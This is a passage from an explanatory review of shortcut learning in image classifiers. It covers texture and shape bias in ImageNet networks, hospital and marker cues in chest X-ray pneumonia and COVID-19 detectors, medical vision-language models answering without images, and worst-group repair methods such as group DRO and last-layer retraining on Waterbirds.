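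They also tested BagNets, networks that classify a picture from small patches without using the patches' positions. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right category among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. When they trained and tested it on the stylised pictures, this fell to 10.0%. Very local cues therefore predict the labels well in ImageNet, which satisfies the data check. But a small patch can contain a corner or a piece of outline as well as a bit of fur, so the result does not show that these cues are specifically texture.

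The network trained on stylised pictures did better than the ordinary one under most of the distortions tested, including noise and low contrast, although it had not trained on any of them. Results were more mixed on a separate benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption. The average error score was 76.7 for ordinary training, 69.3 for training on both ordinary and stylised pictures, and 77.3 for training on stylised pictures alone. The network trained only on stylised pictures was the one with the 81% shape bias, so a stronger shape bias did not by itself make a network more robust. The greater variety of training images may explain the gain from combining the two sets.

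In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the part of ordinary training that produces the bias. They first tested whether convolutional networks have difficulty learning shape, using pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. These networks' use of texture was therefore not an unavoidable result of their architecture.

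A more likely cause was random cropping, a routine training step that gives the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as small as 8% of its area. Such a crop often cuts through an animal's outline but leaves plenty of fur, which makes shape less predictive of the label. When the researchers always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They also altered the appearance of the training pictures. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

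| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Added colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Random crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortion and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

ImageNet accuracy fell as the shape bias rose, as expected if the network was relying less on a cue that helps on the i.i.d. test. The training objective seemed to matter less than the alterations made to the training images. A network trained without labels to match altered versions of the same picture had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for an ordinary classifier trained with the same alterations.

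The standard networks did contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the shape category of a conflict image from the last convolutional layer. It was right 77.9% of the time for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with about 6% for guessing. The bias therefore came at least partly from how the networks used the features they had extracted. In AlexNet, shape became harder to read in the later layers, which turn those features into an answer.

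### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the conflict experiment:

- The textures contain more than texture. Style transfer also copies colours and fragments of local shape, so a boat with the "texture" of a chair contains recognisable pieces of chairs.
- The texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only the object. A network that adds up evidence from every position will receive more evidence for the texture category. This fits the finding that larger image regions are more available to a network.
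- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The original paper partly anticipated these problems. Its definition of texture allows local shapes, and its "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. A network that classifies such an image as "bottle" may well have recognised the shape of a bottle. The dispute over the first objection is therefore partly about what "texture" should cover.

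Geirhos and colleagues had also run a version in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette, on a white background. The networks' texture bias was weaker there, as expected if the second objection is right, although the researchers warn that these images are harder to interpret.

Another ten people were told to ignore the shape and choose the icon that matched the texture, but they still mostly chose the one that matched the shape. According to Hermann and colleagues, the participants identified the right texture only 14.2% of the time. Perhaps people cannot help responding to shape, but the result would look the same if many of the textures were unrecognisable.

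### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose a different test, in which they weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy falls. To weaken texture, they use a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To weaken global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, which destroys the outline but leaves larger parts intact. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts, so they use it to weaken local shape.

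Networks and 20 people classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories as before. The people chose from a list of words without icons and could answer "not clear". Each person saw only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
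| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without much of the texture and 83% without the outline, but only 28% when the small parts were broken up as well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. With a newer training recipe, which used longer training and more varied alterations to the images, the same architecture kept 62% when both the outline and the small parts were broken up. ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%, but it has a different convolutional architecture and trained on more data, so its result does not show the effect of the recipe alone. EfficientNet, another recent convolutional network, did not improve on the standard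 ResNet-50 and kept only 24%.

The contrast between 80% and 28% probably exaggerates the difference between the network's reliance on texture and on local shape, because the treatments were not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues found that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that their method reduces a cue without eliminating it. A filter that removed nearly all the texture might have reduced the network's performance much more.

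Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. To test their effect, the researchers drew the same edges onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, while shuffling the pieces as well reduced it to 7%. The edges therefore account for some of the lost accuracy, but far from all of it.

The scoring rule put the networks at a further disadvantage. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5, whereas a person's correct answer counted however unsure the person was. When the researchers took each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 scored 36% on the 6 × 6 shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2 scored 75%, about the same as people. The order of the cues stayed the same, but the gap between the best networks and humans almost disappeared.

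The choice of categories also affects how much a network depends on texture. A task with 16 categories requires it to tell a dog from a car, while full ImageNet requires it to tell dozens of dog breeds apart. Across all 1,000 categories, the standard network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Losing texture reduced accuracy more than in the 16-category task, though local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories.

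Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, had already shown this dependence on the task in a small experiment with pigs. Some networks learned to distinguish pigs from other hairy animals (cats, dogs and lions), and others learned to distinguish them from animals that are not hairy (hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions). Smoothing the pigs' texture impaired performance more in the second task, where hair set the pigs apart. Burgert and colleagues found a similar pattern across fields. Networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs depended heavily on texture, while those trained on medical images depended more on colour. Convolutional networks therefore do not rely on any single cue by nature. This is consistent with the work of Geirhos and colleagues, who traced the bias to the training data.

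### Preference and reliance

The two main papers have contradictory titles but compatible results, because their experiments measure different things. A conflict test measures *preference*, which is the cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes. A suppression test measures *reliance*, which is how much accuracy a network loses on otherwise natural images when a cue is missing.

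A hypothetical network might give three points to the category suggested by texture and two to the one suggested by shape. On conflict images it would always choose the texture category, so its shape bias would be 0%. Yet removing the texture from ordinary photographs would not reduce its accuracy, because the two points for shape would still pick the right category. The network would always prefer texture when the cues conflict without relying on it to classify ordinary photographs. Similarly, a ResNet-50 can have a shape bias of 22% and still keep 80% of its accuracy when texture is weakened.

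The relevant measure for the shortcut explanation depends on the failure. If a network classifies a leopard-print cushion as a leopard, the texture cue is present and misleading, so the network's preference for texture over shape is relevant. If it fails in fog or on a blurred photograph, fine texture is missing, so its reliance on texture is more relevant. Failures of the second kind are probably more common outside the laboratory, where objects rarely have the texture of a different kind of object.

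### What the shape-bias ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the conflict images themselves in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They found that style transfer lets shape leak into the texture cue and does not control how much of each cue appears in the image. For example, a keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard, and a bear covered in clocks can't be recognised as a bear.

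In one study, 22 people were asked to name both the shape and the texture of conflict images. They were right 78% of the time for shape and 42% for texture. Agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This makes the human shape bias of 95.9% less impressive, because people can hardly choose the texture category if they cannot tell what the texture is.

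Shape bias also does not measure how often a network recognises either cue, because the formula depends only on the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that gives the shape category for 8% of images and the texture category for 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a network that gives them for 80% and 20%, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture, without becoming any better at recognising shape.

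In one clear example from Hermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 first trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels in the usual way. But it gave barely more shape answers (14.2% compared with 13.5%) and far fewer texture answers (29.8% compared with 48.2%). The distortions and larger crops in the earlier table more than tripled the number of shape answers, so the gain in shape bias there was real.

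Kim and colleagues also object to restricting the networks' answers to a few categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the options makes it look as though the network recognised the cat. When they allowed every ImageNet category, convolutional networks gave the shape category for an average of 4% of conflict images and the texture category for 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with every category allowed and 40% with the restricted list, so the scoring method alone can make a large difference.

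Their alternative test presents shape and texture separately, with shape shown as white contours on a black background and texture as rearranged patches from inside the object. The network ranks all the categories for each picture, and its score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct one. Texture accounted for 0.49 of the total score of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The researchers chose ten categories that are easy to recognise by shape and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, so the balance between the cues depends partly on their selection. The test also measures how well a network can use each cue in isolation, not which cue it prefers when the two conflict or how much it relies on either in a photograph.

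In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) also avoid the ratio, by generating sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures, which it cannot do from the contents of the patches alone. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs.

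Training on stylised images greatly increased the shape bias but hardly changed this score. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues had apparently taught to use shape may therefore have learned little about how the parts of an object fit together. Their higher shape bias could come from ignoring texture, or from using contours that are longer than a small patch but much shorter than a whole object.

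### Models trained with language

Some models trained on images with captions are closer to humans. In the study by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images to their texts, kept 76% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, the same share as people. Doshi and colleagues compared two image Transformers with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The one trained on category labels recognised 24% of the anagram pairs, while SigLIP, trained on images with text, recognised 78%.

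Language may help these models, but they also differ from ordinary classifiers in the amount and variety of their training images. A network evidently does not need language to become sensitive to the arrangement of parts, since DINOv2, which was trained without captions or labels, recognised 61% of the pairs. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from language moved image classifiers towards shape, but this is weaker support for a role of language because it comes from a conflict test, which measures only preference.

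*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), which Geirhos co-authored, found that a system combining an image network with a language model does not simply inherit its texture or shape bias from the image network. In some of these systems, the wording of the prompt could shift the answers towards either texture or shape, so a shape-bias figure measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

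### Local cues as the shortcut

There is good evidence that older ImageNet networks used local cues differently from people. BagNets show that small patches are enough to classify many ImageNet pictures. Conflict images show that such cues can override an object's outline, and the standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than people did when the object's small parts were broken up. The conflict experiment cannot establish that the decisive cue was texture, because its swap changed texture, colour and fragments of shape together. By the swap check, "local cues" is a better-supported name for the shortcut than "texture".

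It is less clear how many failures this shortcut explains. Sketches are a good test because they remove texture and colour but keep an object's lines. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 scored 76.6% on ImageNet photographs and 22.4% on sketches of the same categories. Their network with the strongest shape bias (62.2%) scored 30.5% on the sketches. Switching the network's preference from texture to shape therefore recovered about 8 of the 54 percentage points lost on sketches. Most of the drop must have another cause, or come from a shortcut that the shape-bias score does not detect.

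## Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Researchers had to infer which cue a network was using in photographs, but in medical scans they can look up one suspected cue, because records show which hospital took each image. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays still worked at other hospitals. The pneumonia detector mentioned at the start, which had learned to recognise hospitals, comes from this study.

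They used 158,323 scans: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same convolutional network separately on scans from the NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, and used the Indiana scans only for testing. The table gives the *AUC* for each network, the chance that it scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

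| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on scans from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new scans from the two together, but only 0.733 on those from the NIH and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai. Compared with networks trained on each hospital alone, it was hardly better at Mount Sinai and slightly worse at the NIH.

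### How a hospital's name can look like a diagnosis

Pneumonia rates were 34.2% among scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% among those from the NIH. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The hospital also used a looser labelling standard, under which a scan was positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Because the rates differed so much, knowing the hospital helped greatly in predicting the label. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking scans by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

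A small example shows why. Suppose hospital A has 30 scans, 10 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 81 scans, one of them with pneumonia. A rule gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one. There are 11 × 100 = 1,100 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one:

- In 800 pairs the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the rule ranks them correctly.
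- In 20 pairs it is the other way round, and the rule is wrong.
- In 280 pairs both patients are from the same hospital. The rule gives them equal scores, which count as half right.

The AUC is (800 + 140) / 1,100, or about 0.85. Within either hospital it is exactly 0.5, so the rule would be useless to a doctor at A or B.

The real test set had nearly the same proportions. In about 73% of its pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. The network's scores within each hospital were modest, so to score 0.931 overall it must have ranked nearly all of those pairs correctly.

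A network can only use this cue if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH scans, 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans and 95.6% of Indiana scans. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

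Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%.

### Why pooling more data can make it worse

The hospital a scan came from is a useful cue for disease only when developers pool training scans from hospitals with different rates of disease. If all the scans come from one hospital, the cue is the same for sick and healthy patients.

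To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied the split of cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, new scans from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
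| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Of the five networks, the one trained on equal rates scored lowest on the i.i.d. test and highest in Indiana. Anyone who chose the network with the highest i.i.d. score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

The study passes the data check, and the balanced sets come close to passing the retraining check, since the gap between the two tests almost disappeared. The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse elsewhere is weaker. Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest-scoring one. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals even had the best score in Indiana, although its i.i.d. score greatly overestimated its performance there.

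It is also not obvious why a hospital cue would hurt the network's performance on Indiana scans. If the cue added the same amount to every Indiana scan's score, their ranking would not change. It could hurt performance if some Indiana scans happened to look more like Mount Sinai's than others, or if the network had learned less about lungs because the cue already predicted so many of the training labels.

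Zech and colleagues showed that hospital marks were easy to read and that performance depended on how informative the marks were. They did not run the swap check, which would have meant altering the marks in a scan to see whether the pneumonia score changed.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers built COVID-19 detectors by taking positive scans from one source and negative scans from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this arrangement with 408 positive scans, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive scans from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single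 hospital.

DeGrave's thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), includes an expanded version of the study. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new scans from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish scans. For networks trained on the Spanish data, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first dataset. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the first group lost about half of its apparent skill and the second about three fifths.

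To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted areas where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19: left and right markers, arrows from journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

A saliency map is only suggestive, so the researchers also edited the scans. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative scan raised the negative scan's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive scan's score fell, though the network still classified it as positive. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another negative scan, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in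 positive scans, raised the predicted odds several hundredfold, but the probability stayed below 1%. DeGrave reports that both effects also held in a random sample of scans.

When the researchers cropped away the edges of the X-rays, where most of the markers are, and retrained the networks, accuracy at other hospitals did not improve, probably because many other features carried the same information about the source.

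Better data helped more. The researchers built a third dataset, in which positive and negative scans came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. It had about one twentieth as many images as the second dataset, yet networks trained on it scored 0.80 on the first dataset, compared with 0.70 before. The COVID-19 study therefore passes all three checks, although the retraining result is less certain because the first dataset, which served as the outside test, still had positive and negative scans from different sources. Part of the 0.80 could have come from cues that happened to work there too.

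DeGrave and colleagues give patient sex as a possible example of a shortcut that would still help a detector on the outside test. In both original datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and networks could recognise a patient's sex from scans in either one.

### Cues in newer datasets

This shortcut is still possible. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained a network to identify which of four widely used public collections a scan came from. The network was almost always right, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. This result alone does not pass the data check, because a scan's source is a useful cue only if it also predicts the disease.

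*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more direct test of a dataset. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative scans, its property predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test therefore shows, before anyone trains a diagnostic network on COVIDx, that these two properties could serve as shortcuts.

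Some cues come from medical practice and are present at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so scans that show a collapsed lung often show a drain too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that researchers have found classifiers relying on drains in several large collections, and similar behaviour in models trained on images with text. Zech and colleagues had warned that such a model might miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. To expose this shortcut, researchers have to score the model separately on patients without drains, because an ordinary test at another hospital will contain the same cue.

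### Answering without the image

Vision-language models, which combine a language model with a network that processes images, can also take a shortcut by answering from the wording of the question. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Many of these questions describe the patient's case, so a model may answer well from the text alone without taking a shortcut. The researchers therefore also selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. The table shows accuracy for five of the models. Guessing would give 20% on the selected questions.

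| | *New England Journal* questions, with image | Without image | 175 selected questions, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored so low on the selected questions because it usually refused to answer without the image, which is what a doctor would want. The other models did much better than chance. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The original options had evidently helped it to guess, or to recall a question it had seen in training. The benchmark passes the data check, since the text predicts the answers, but these results do not show how much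 the models rely on the text when they have the image.

In another test, which is closer to a swap check, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues see this as evidence of shortcuts, but the results also show that the models were using the images. A model that ignored them would have kept its original answers and got almost all of the altered questions wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

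In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence that a model can do well on a chest X-ray benchmark using text alone. They fine-tuned a small language model, which cannot process images, on the questions and answers from a large one. On the held-out test, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

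They also found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. This figure overstates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 71% of its original accuracy.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that ten models answered between 45% and 88% of the time when the image was blank or the wrong one, and that training them to decline reduced this to between 3% and 18%. After training, the models also sometimes refused to answer when the image was valid. This experiment is not the retraining check, because the wording of the questions remained as informative as before.

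In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used the most careful design so far. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a scan showed a particular finding, they kept the wording the same and swapped in another patient's scan. A system that answers correctly should change its answer if the two patients differ on that finding and keep it otherwise.

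One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything, so the swap shows conclusively that the image had no effect on its answers. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the vision-language models, changed 54% of its correct answers when the finding differed and 22% when it did not. It was clearly using the image, but it kept nearly half of its answers when they had become wrong. This could be due to a shortcut or to poor reading of X-rays, and the swap cannot distinguish between them.

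A raw score can mean little, because a system can score well without receiving the image. A text-only medical model scored 55.3% overall, ahead of two of the models that had the scans. It scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where the finding was always present, mostly by answering "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

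Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 30% of Gemma's correct answers but only 6% of an image-only classifier's, although that classifier was the most accurate system on questions about whether a finding was present. The classifier probably draws on other parts of the scan, which may contain further signs of the disease or marks left by a scanner or a department.

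## Birds on the wrong background, and what retraining repairs

DeGrave and colleagues improved their COVID-19 detector by building a better dataset. That is often impossible, so many researchers have tried to repair networks using data that still contain the shortcut. They usually test their methods on *Waterbirds*, a set of bird pictures. The kind of repair that works is also evidence about what the network had learned, which helps test whether shortcut learning explains its failures.

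### Pasting birds onto backgrounds

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) documents this failure in real photographs of cows on beaches. For one such picture, an image recognition system's top labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. These photographs may differ from typical ones in more than the background, since the cow may also be further away or in an unusual pose.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) avoided this ambiguity by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a forest). In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background. The accuracies in the table come from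 *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training pictures | Test accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |

The average accuracy is 97.3% when each group is weighted by its share of the training data. A rule that used only the background would score 95.0% on this measure, despite getting every mismatched bird wrong. Worst-group accuracy, here 72.6%, reveals poor performance on a group even when the average is high.

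The size of the gap depends heavily on the training settings. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 until it classified every training picture correctly, and its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 60.0%. When they stopped after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, although average accuracy was 93.8%. A method's improvement over "ordinary training" therefore depends partly on which version it is compared with.

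Waterbirds passes the data check because the researchers built the background cue into the dataset, and the test pictures with mismatched backgrounds provide a swap check. For the retraining check, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained the same kind of network on a version with balanced backgrounds (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022). Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 73.8% after training on the skewed version. The background shortcut therefore accounts for most of the errors on mismatched birds.

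### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which 56 pictures out of 4,795 contribute very little. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest one:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of [ (1/n_g) × sum of loss(θ; x, y) over the examples in g ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The method requires a group label for every training example, but the network does not receive these labels as input.

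Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight and adjust the weights gradually:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network using the example's gradient multiplied by the group's weight.

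Groups with higher losses gain weight relative to the others during training. With η = 0.1, for example, a loss of 2 increases a group's weight by 22% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 increases it by 1%.

This objective has little effect if the network can memorise the training set, because every group's loss then falls to almost zero. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented memorisation by penalising the squared weights or stopping training early. On Waterbirds, the penalty was 10,000 times the usual strength.

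| Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The penalty made ordinary training much worse, which fits Puli and colleagues' argument that a preference for small weights favours the shortcut. If a network cannot memorise the exceptions, its average loss can still be low even though it misclassifies them. Under group DRO those errors dominate the loss, so a low loss requires a rule that works for every group.

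Small groups still generalise less well than large ones. With the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points below training accuracy for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With their best setting, C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

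On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 91.4% after a wider search over settings, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. A much simpler method, sampling equally often from every group, reached 88.0%, so most of the gain came from balancing the groups. On a language task, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO did about 11 points better.

### Training twice

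Labelling the group of every training picture is expensive. The method that Liu and colleagues propose, Just Train Twice, uses a first model's mistakes as a substitute. They train this model briefly and collect the training pictures it gets wrong in an error set, E. They then train a second model to minimise

λ × (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other pictures)

In practice, each picture in E appears λ times per pass and every other picture appears once. The first round of training has to stop early, because a model that has memorised the data makes no mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes worked well.

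The second model had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training, and its average accuracy was four points lower. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of it. But about half of the set were waterbirds on water, judging by the figures Liu and colleagues give for each group, and the background shortcut gives the right answer for those. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified these birds because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Removing them from the error set lowered the final worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of the method's success comes from correcting the imbalance between the two classes rather than from counteracting the shortcut.

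### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO and Just Train Twice both retrain the whole network, which would be necessary if it had learned the wrong features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether it had. A network's last layer gives each class a score by adding up the features from the earlier layers, each multiplied by a weight. Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, changes only those weights:

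1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Select an equal number of examples from each group, preferably from data that the network did not train on.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

In the main experiments, they repeated the last two steps with ten random selections from the validation set and averaged the weights.

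| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |

The comparison with group DRO on Waterbirds slightly favours refitting, because refitting learned from the validation pictures, while group DRO used them only to choose settings. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that the validation set has 1,199 pictures. Since Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in that set equally between the two backgrounds, it should contain well over 100 waterbirds on land, about twice as many as the training set. But the extra pictures could not change the frozen layers, so the features must already have contained the information needed to tell the birds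 apart.

The original last layer also used some of this information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on birds against a plain grey background, without refitting anything.

| Backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

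Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds almost perfectly once the misleading background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a Waterbirds picture were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the network errs when the background's contribution outweighs the bird's.

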